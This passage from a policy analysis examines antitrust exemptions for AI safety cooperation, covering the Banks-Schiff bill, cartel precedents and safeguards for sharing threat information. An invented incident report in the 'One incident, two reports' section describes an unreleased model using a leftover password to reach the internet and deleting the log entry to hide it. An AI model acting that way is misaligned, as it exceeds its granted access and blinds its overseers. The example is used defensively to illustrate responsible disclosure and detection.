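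Some uses of this clause would be modest. A recent executive order asked, but did not require, developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Just Security gives the example of several companies that are willing to allow more time but fear losing ground to the others. If they agreed on 90 days, officials would have three times as long to test the models, and customers would wait up to two months longer for them. The government could achieve the same result by requiring 90 days from every developer.

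The clause also seems broad enough to cover Amodei's second step, a limit on how fast developers build self-improving AI. Such a limit would restrict development, and the bill counts dangerous self-improvement among the risks it covers. Just Security's description, "targeted", therefore fits the information-sharing clause better than this one. The bill probably wouldn't help the defendants in the Buist lawsuit, because they filed no notice before the alleged agreement.

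The bill's list of excluded conduct applies only to information sharing, even though an agreement to slow down can harm customers far more than a jailbreak report can. In the earlier example, three developers agree to block a reseller until all of them consent to restore its access. They could not defend this as information sharing, because the bill excludes boycotts from that protection. But they might call it an agreement to limit the "use" of their models, file a notice and claim the second protection. A court might reject that argument, but the drafters could easily have prevented it by applying the exclusions to both protections.

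The Attorney General can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if their agreement is likely to increase the overall security risk. For example, the Department might argue that an American slowdown would let less careful Chinese developers take the lead. But harm to customers is not a ground for stopping an agreement that meets the purpose test, so a pause that cost subscribers billions of dollars and made everyone only slightly safer could remain exempt.

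Subscribers might not know about the delay, because the notices would be exempt from public disclosure. The Department could use them only in deciding whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of a dangerous capability than for the names of the participants and the length of the delay, which the Department could publish in a short summary, as it already does for research ventures.

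The bill sets no limit on how long an agreement may last, and the exemption has no expiry date. The purpose test partly makes up for this. If developers agreed to wait six months and solved the problem after four, they would struggle to prove that the last two months served only security. However, someone outside the companies would first have to find out that they had solved it.

In March, Felstead proposed tighter conditions, under which Congress would amend the research-venture statute to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". The delay clause in the Banks-Schiff bill is not transparent to the public and has no time limit, and the Department can review an agreement only by going to court. Felstead also suggested a separate exemption for sharing information, modelled on the cybersecurity law. In June,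 he called a statutory duty to stop at certain danger thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely to be enacted soon.

Amodei's waiver is harder to assess because he has published no terms for it. He described it as narrow and meant for some safety conversations, but Stan reports that he also thought coordination on pace would need one. A waiver that let companies carry out a slowdown would be much broader than one that only let them discuss it. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them slow development together.

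The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it would protect | Oversight | Duration | Main exclusions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Not yet decided | Justice Department and FTC | Until withdrawn | Not yet decided | Comments requested in February; experts still asking for guidance in November |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute safe harbor | Joint work on AI safety and security | Justice Department and FTC | Not stated | Agreements on price, output, wages or customers; unjustified exclusion; unnecessary sensitive data | Submitted to the agencies in May |
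| Felstead's change to the research-venture statute | Limits on output tied to a specific risk | A review process, reviewer not named | Limited, length not stated | Limits with no demonstrable link to safety | A proposal without draft text |
| Banks-Schiff bill, sharing | Information and assistance on six risks | Courts; the Attorney General can seek an injunction | No expiry date | Price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, price and cost data | Introduced in July |
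| Banks-Schiff bill, delay | Agreements to delay or limit AI because of the same risks | The same, plus advance notice to the Justice Department | No expiry date | No separate list | Introduced in July |
| Amodei's waiver | Some safety conversations, perhaps also pacing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No published terms; administration critical |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. There is no sign that either chamber has voted on it since. Its supporters have also tried to use the annual defense bill as a faster route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. By mid-September she described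 the attempt in the past tense, which suggests that the exemption had run into trouble.

### "Deeply suspicious"

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded to Amodei's essay within three days. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and said that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

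Ferguson's argument could hold even if the companies are sincere. Costly rules can keep new competitors out, and an exemption can weaken competition among the companies already in the market, so each makes the other more dangerous. In the first section's example, if regulation cut the monthly chance of a new entrant or product ending the collusion from 10% to 5%, the collusion could survive even if cheating took seven months to detect, up from three.

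A developer could ask for both binding rules and an antitrust exemption in good faith, because it may want permission to cooperate until Congress passes the rules. Suspicions of bad faith would be easier to answer if the exemption ended when the rules took effect, but the Banks-Schiff bill contains no such provision.

Ferguson accepts some official guidance. In 2024, as a commissioner, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. His colleague Melissa Holyoak also dissented, complaining that the agencies had given no hint of a replacement. Supporting guidelines is consistent with opposing a suspension of the law, since guidelines can explain the law while leaving it in force.

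By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360, a moat being a business advantage that keeps competitors away. The administration is friendlier to sharing threat data, and in April Kratsios promised that it would help companies coordinate against distillation. The two positions are consistent, because a developer can close a fraudulent account without slowing its own work.

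Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are blunter and call the exemption request "a ruse". They do not reject safety talks, though, and offer a way for companies to structure them without an exemption until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Smaller developers have reason to worry about both parts of the companies' request. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that the largest developers can absorb compliance costs that burden smaller rivals, and are presenting themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. He also reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. Their view matters because states can bring their own antitrust cases.

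The bill's supporters reply that it would protect small companies too. Just Security points out that start-ups can't join the Forum and have less money for legal reviews, so a clear exemption might help them most. This is a fair argument for start-ups that want to cooperate with one another. But the bill protects any two organisations that share information and doesn't require them to admit a third, so the leading developers could keep their best warnings to themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's proposal is better here, because a group that excluded others without a good reason would lose its protection.

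### What antitrust experts preferred

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber describes the panelists as coming from across the political spectrum. In the answers, published on 17 November, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

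Of the seven respondents the Chamber quotes, two rejected an exemption without asking for guidance. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that major developers lack the incentive to keep AI safe. The other thought a standards body could address safety under existing law. Four wanted guidance but no exemption, and several mentioned business review letters. One of the four wrote "But please, no exemption" and expected Congress to produce something incoherent, but also wished for better antitrust agencies. The seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

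One expert who favoured guidance warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought guidance safer than a statute because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily if technology changes. A developer's lawyer might consider a statute safer, since guidance that officials can easily withdraw offers less security for a project lasting several years.

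The panel is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general believe. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and did not say how many answered. It also withheld their names, so readers can't check whether a contributor has worked for an AI company or one of its competitors. The question's wording also made the main choice unclear, because the second of the two suggested answers combined an exemption with guidance. Several respondents had to explain that they wanted only one of these.

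The answers still carry some weight because the experts gave reasons that anyone can assess, and because one might have expected a business lobby to find more support for relaxing antitrust law. But the Chamber asked about slowing the release of AI, not about exchanging jailbreaks or evidence of distillation. The experts' opposition therefore counts mainly against the delay clause in the Banks-Schiff bill and Amodei's request for a waiver, and much less against an exemption limited to sharing threat data.

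## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and which safeguards follow

Anyone drafting a safe harbor or exemption has to decide which features of cooperation make it dangerous. The cases differ in what the companies shared, who could see it and what the companies gave up.

| Case | Information shared | Who could see it | Oversight | Outsiders | Restraint | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
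| Sugar Institute | Announced prices, sales terms, each refiner's deliveries | Members | The Institute's staff and investigators | Buyers, who got only national totals | Secret discounts | Restraint proved in court; margins more than doubled |
| Danish concrete | Each plant's actual prices | Everyone | Competition authority | Nobody | No agreement, but large discounts disappeared | Price rise measured; cause likely but not certain |
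| Agri Stats | Meat processors' prices, costs and output | Participating processors | Agri Stats, a private firm | Grocers and restaurants | Prices and output | Alleged; settled |
| American car makers | Patents, technical data, installation plans | Association members | Association committees | Regulators, from some findings | Installation dates and publicity | Alleged; settled |
| German car makers | AdBlue tank sizes, ranges and consumption | The three companies | The companies | Car buyers | Cleaning exhaust better than the law required | Restraint admitted; extra pollution not proved |
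| European car recycling | Approach to recycling fees and advertising | Participating car makers and their association | The same | Recyclers and car buyers | Payments to recyclers, recycling claims | Restraint admitted; effect on recycling not proved |
| Cigarette makers | Research, legal and publicity strategy | The companies and their lawyers | Executives and lawyers | Smokers | Claims that one brand was less harmful | Fraud proved in court |
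| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Six members | A board of members' staff | Other developers, customers, governments | None known | Only possible |
| Distillation data | Signs of copying | Participating companies, some cloud providers and authorities | The companies and the Forum | Other developers, suspected customers | None known | Only possible |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Results for released models | Everyone | The two companies | Nobody | None known | Only possible |
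| Talks on pacing | Public statements; private talks of unknown content | Everyone; participants only | None known | Subscribers, smaller developers | Speed of development | Alleged in *Buist* |

The table overrepresents cases that went badly, because harmless cooperation rarely ends up in court. Even so, it shows that neither secrecy nor purpose is a reliable sign of whether cooperation will do harm. Anyone in Denmark could read the concrete prices, and the car makers' joint work on smog and AdBlue had a respectable purpose.

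In most of the cases with strong evidence, companies gave up the freedom to outdo their rivals or to tell customers when they had. A sugar refiner could not secretly offer a good customer a better deal. The German car makers signalled that they would not clean exhaust beyond the legal limit, and the cigarette makers stopped claiming that their brands were less harmful. The Danish plants gave up no such freedom, but publication removed the reason for secret discounts. A safety forum could therefore do harm by restricting its members or by showing them one another's commercial conduct.

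Companies can move from harmless talk into either problem even when the same people are meeting for the same reason. The European Commission gives the example of competitors who meet to agree on a common position about future environmental laws. They may compare historical facts about their existing products. But if they start to discuss products still in development, or how each would react to the others, they may reach an understanding that none of them will do more than the law requires. The Commission would treat that understanding as a restriction by object.

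### Where AI differs

Because there are very few frontier developers, collusion is easier to arrange, and each developer's figures are easier to infer from an average. A single information exchange can also cover most of the market.

AI products also change much faster than sugar or concrete. The Commission's guidelines list fast growth and frequent entry as conditions that make collusion harder, but add that companies in an unstable market can compensate by exchanging information more often. A monthly report on every developer's progress would therefore help a cartel far more than warnings that companies send only when something goes wrong.

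Cheaper outside rivals limit what AI companies could gain from fixing prices, as foreign refiners did in sugar, but these rivals may be a weaker check on an agreement to slow development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because China would have less to copy or steal. If they are right, pacing is more workable internationally. This is the best answer to the national security objection, but it also strengthens the antitrust objection, because customers who disliked the slowdown would have no better supplier to turn to.

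Much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who never bought it. Customers of a price cartel pay more and have a reason to complain. If developers secretly agreed to skip an expensive safety test, their customers might get new models sooner and at lower prices, while the people at risk would know nothing about the agreement.

This also complicates a common argument against letting companies set the pace. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp warns that competitors would choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which would almost certainly be much less than the best amount. That is the usual result when the harm falls on customers. But if outsiders bear most of the risk, the most profitable speed could be slower than customers want and still faster than is safe. Companies would be poor judges of the pace in either case,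 but they might err by moving too fast, not too slowly as antitrust lawyers expect.

### Which safety information would help a cartel

Safety information ranges from facts about attackers to facts about a company's own plans. From least to most useful to a cartel, the main kinds are:

1. Attack signatures, such as a malicious prompt or an attacker's network address. These reveal almost nothing about the developer. The Commission's guidelines discuss social media platforms that pass on the names and network addresses of counterfeit sellers, and consider such data unlikely to be commercially sensitive.
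2. Incident reports. A report about a model already on sale gives away little, but one about an unreleased model may reveal that it exists and how close it is to completion.
3. Evaluation results. Anyone can test a released model. Results for an unreleased one show rivals how strong their next competitor will be, and the Commission has treated the exchange of future product features as a restriction by object.
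4. Training schedules, which show when a developer expects to have a stronger model.
5. Release dates, which show rivals how long they can safely take over their own launches.
6. Future prices and private discounts. Published prices add little, but a rival that knows next quarter's price has no need to guess how low to go.

The order of the last three depends on what the cartel wants to restrain. If developers have secretly agreed to hold back, an accurate training schedule would let the others spot a cheat before training began. A release date might reveal the cheating only months later, and a price list might never reveal it.

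Felstead adds a less obvious risk, that safety work could lead companies to specialise. Two developers can sensibly divide a list of tests to avoid duplicating work. If they also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, they have divided the market, which is normally illegal per se.

Anthropic recently made part of its training schedule public. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company has delayed its next model's pretraining (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

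Anthropic apparently took both steps on its own, so they do not by themselves amount to an agreement. The public has a good reason to know about the 14-day rule. The start date is more useful to competitors, although outsiders also need it to check that the delay happened. European guidance does not accept a wish to inform investors as an excuse for telling competitors something a company would normally keep from them. It also advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what rivals do, so an unconditional delay is safer than an offer to wait if others wait.

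### One incident, two reports

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, discovers a dangerous failure in its next model, Heron 4. An engineer who wanted to be helpful might send the other developers this report:

> On 3 March our unreleased model, Heron 4, found a password that an engineer had left in its test environment. It used the password to reach the internet, then deleted the log entry. This happened in 3 of 40 long coding tasks. Heron 4 scores 91% on our hacking test, up from 64% for Heron 3, and the problem began after we doubled its training on long tasks. Removing stored passwords, blocking outgoing connections and writing logs to a separate machine stopped the problem. Training ends in May. The repair has delayed the release from 1 July to 22 July, and we have told the two banks that ordered early access.

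A rival that reads this on 4 March knows that it has 20 weeks before Heron 4 arrives, roughly how good the model will be and which kind of customer wants it. It could use that time to make its own model safer, or just to postpone an expensive launch. A second version leaves out the commercial details and gives more help with the repair:

> In 3 of 40 long coding tasks, an AI agent found a password left in its test environment, used it to reach the internet and deleted the log entry. Any agent that can read files and run commands may be able to do the same. Developers can check for this by leaving a decoy password in the environment and keeping a second copy of the log on a machine the agent cannot reach. They can fix the problem by removing stored passwords, blocking outgoing connections by default and writing logs only to the separate machine. These changes stopped the behaviour in 400 further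 tasks. We ask developers to check any agent with this kind of access within seven days.

Larkfield has removed its name, the model's name, the hacking scores, the customers and every date, none of which would help a rival find or fix the flaw. It has added a deadline, a way to reproduce the problem and evidence that the repair works.

The sentence about training is harder to handle. Other developers may need to know that more training on long tasks made the behaviour more likely, but saying that Larkfield doubled that training gives them a clue to how it built a stronger model. Larkfield could leave the sentence out of its first warning, then share it with a few security staff at other companies if those companies can't reproduce the failure.

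Removing the company's name gives limited protection among six members because the others may guess who sent the report, especially if only two members have agents that could do this. Larkfield should therefore assume they know, and take more care over the dates and scores than over its name.

The removed details may still belong in a report to the government. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which helps companies learn from one another, from incident reporting, which goes one way to an authority and serves oversight. An official, unlike a rival, may need to know the company, the model and the planned release date. The Forum also argues that near misses often suit voluntary sharing better than formal reports, so a flaw like Larkfield's might never reach an official unless the law set a low threshold for reporting. If Heron 4 were already on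 sale, its customers would need a warning too.

### Safeguards that rest mainly on argument

An independent host could check reports like Larkfield's and remove commercial details before rivals see them. That would catch careless disclosures by engineers as well as deliberate signals. According to the law firm Steptoe, companies that cooperate on regulatory matters very commonly appoint an outside trustee to collect and combine their data. But Agri Stats was also an outside firm, and according to the Justice Department it spread the sensitive data itself. The host's instructions matter more than its independence, because a host funded by members' fees has a reason to give them the information they want. Under the Commission's guidelines, a host that knowingly helps competitors collude can also be liable. A host also creates a security risk, since an attacker who broke into its files might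 find every developer's unrepaired flaws in one place.

Companies can instead limit who reads the reports. The Commission recommends "clean teams", groups of employees who take no part in commercial operations and follow strict confidentiality rules. This would keep a warning about Heron 4 away from the people who plan a rival's launches. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) regretted that the guidance on clean teams was so brief and objected to how completely it seems to separate their members from commercial work.

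Clean teams could be a heavy burden for AI developers, because the engineers who understand a new failure best are often the ones building the next model. If a company has 12 experts on controlling agents and puts three in a clean team, a quarter of them can no longer work on its products. A waiting period before clean-team members return to product work would limit what they carry back, but would make the post less attractive. No case in the table tests whether separation works.

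Official observers could prevent members from using a safety meeting to discuss release dates. The Defense Production Act already requires officials to attend certain meetings between competitors, although there is little evidence on how well this prevents collusion. Companies may also be less candid in front of an observer if they fear penalties. Congress could let observers report suspected collusion while barring regulators from penalising a company merely for disclosing a flaw.

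Critics also object that the companies could capture the officials, especially any who hope to work for a developer. Officials can also do harm without being captured, as the Danish authority did. The right expertise may be hard to find in one agency. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel argued that weighing competition against other benefits is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" that enforce antitrust law. A technical official and an antitrust official could attend together, which would cost more but make it harder for the companies to win over or mislead both.

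Observers need power as well as knowledge. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banking regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company cannot impose such penalties and can at most resign or go public, if the contract allows it.

A time limit prevents companies from continuing an emergency arrangement after the emergency has ended. The Commission says that producers of essential medicines who share data during a shortage must stop once the shortage is no longer urgent enough to justify it. Developers could set a similar end point for a temporary limit on a dangerous capability. If nobody knows how long a particular repair will take, it is better to end the limit when the repair is complete than on a fixed date, but someone other than the companies must then decide when it is complete.

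Exchanges of ordinary warnings about attacks do not need an expiry date, because the attacks will continue. The repeated lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law show how a time limit on legal protection can create uncertainty without removing any anticompetitive conduct. A regular review would be more useful for these exchanges, but an agreement to delay models should end automatically unless an official renews it.

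### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Lawyers at meetings can prevent the most obvious offences, as the Sugar Institute's lawyer did when a member proposed output limits. But according to Louis Placé's notes, the refiners coordinated partly by explaining themselves to one another. A lawyer at an AI safety meeting should therefore also interrupt a member that starts to explain a launch date or reassure rivals about its plans, even if nobody has proposed an agreement.

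The Commission advises companies to review the agenda beforehand, record any objection in the minutes and, if the discussion continues, leave in a way that makes the reason obvious. These steps take little effort for a scheduled meeting, but legal review of every message could slow an urgent warning. The Forum could approve a standard form in advance, with fields for the technique, the test and the repair but none for dates or prices. Engineers could then send a completed form immediately, and a lawyer could check a sample afterwards.

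Open membership is meant to stop established companies from keeping useful warnings from their rivals. The Commission allows a data pool to charge a fee if the fee is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. But if any company could join, an attacker or a developer that copies other members' models might join too. The Forum could require good security without requiring a model near the frontier. It could also give smaller developers the repair instructions without the most dangerous examples.

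*Allied Tube* showed that open membership is not enough. Hovenkamp also cites *Hydrolevel*, in which competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to reject a rival's boiler safety device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982. A safety body therefore needs conflict-of-interest rules and a way for a rejected company to appeal to someone who does not work for its rivals.

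A private standards body with fair procedures has a good chance of surviving a challenge in an American court. In *Eliason* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld a private sanitation body's standards for commercial refrigerators, saying that a challenger must show discrimination in the approval process or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable." Hovenkamp considers such bodies, of which he says about 600 already operate in the United States, much more promising than an agreement among AI companies to restrain innovation. Insurers sometimes belong to these bodies and may refuse to cover products that fail the standard. That would give an AI safety standard some force without developers having to punish one another, but it could also shut out a small developer whose safe product the standard's writers had not considered.

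Fairly good evidence supports removing company-level detail. The figures from the Sugar Institute and the Danish authority identified individual sellers, and many Agri Stats reports allegedly did too. None of these cases compares identifiable data with averages in the same market, so how much removing the detail helps is unknown. With so few frontier developers, it may be safest not to collect commercial figures at all.

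A recent settlement requires both older data and less geographic detail. RealPage sells software that helps competing landlords set rents. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced terms that require RealPage to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and not to model local effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also keep discussion of pricing strategies out of certain meetings it hosts. WSOC-TV reports that a North Carolina judge has since approved the settlement. AI developers sell much the same models across the country, so they have no local markets to combine in this way.

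The first section's formula suggests that a short delay does little to prevent collusion. Suppose companies discount the future only because their arrangement might end, and can detect cheating only through the shared data. With data 45 days old, collusion survives unless it has more than about a 24% chance of ending each month. That limit falls to about 13% with a three-month delay and 3% with a 12-month delay. A year's delay would therefore protect customers in a wider range of markets than the three-month delay in the Danish case.

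A developer can't wait a year, or even a week, to hear about a dangerous jailbreak, but it needs only the technique and the repair right away. The host could send those immediately and hold back the company's name and any results for unreleased models until after the launch. The first warning can also be incomplete. The Forum advises against reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. Larkfield could send its decoy test on the first day and its explanation a month later.

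Whether publication works well depends on the kind of information. The Danish case is good evidence against publishing each seller's actual prices in a concentrated market. The car cases support publishing safety results, because Los Angeles County rewarded Chrysler for cleaner exhaust, while the European car makers found it worthwhile to agree to stay silent about recycling. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes. Buyers can do that only if they can compare the companies' safety records.

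Publication can also help attackers, especially before every developer has fixed a flaw. The Forum could first publish the number and type of flaws, then describe particular techniques once they are no longer dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* outlines a middle course, in which the Forum would give some non-members access to tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

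A strict duty to publish could also reduce sharing. One participant in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might approve sending research to other developers even if they would refuse to publish it. An independent auditor who read those private exchanges could still give the public some assurance without exposing each document.

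The strongest evidence for rules set by government comes from California's exhaust law, which pushed the car makers to introduce their controls a model year earlier. Government rules could also reduce how much rivals need to know about one another. If six developers monitor one another's training, each must learn about five competitors, which means 30 flows of sensitive information. If they report to a regulator instead, only six flows are needed, and none goes to a rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such legislation. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, far longer than the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted alone. An inspector could check that every developer had waited without telling any of them when the others would finish.

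Hovenkamp doubts that legislation can do this well, because too many interest groups shape it and it responds slowly to change. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, believes existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement would come after the harm. Congress could answer part of his objection to legislation by writing the duty to test into law and letting an agency update the tests. That would be faster than passing a new statute each time, but it would give companies another chance to influence the details.

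The best defense against regulatory capture may be a source of advice independent of the companies. California could press the car makers because outside suppliers had built working devices, which made it harder to argue that exhaust controls were not ready. An AI regulator would need its own computing power and its own evaluators, who could run a test that a developer had called impossible.
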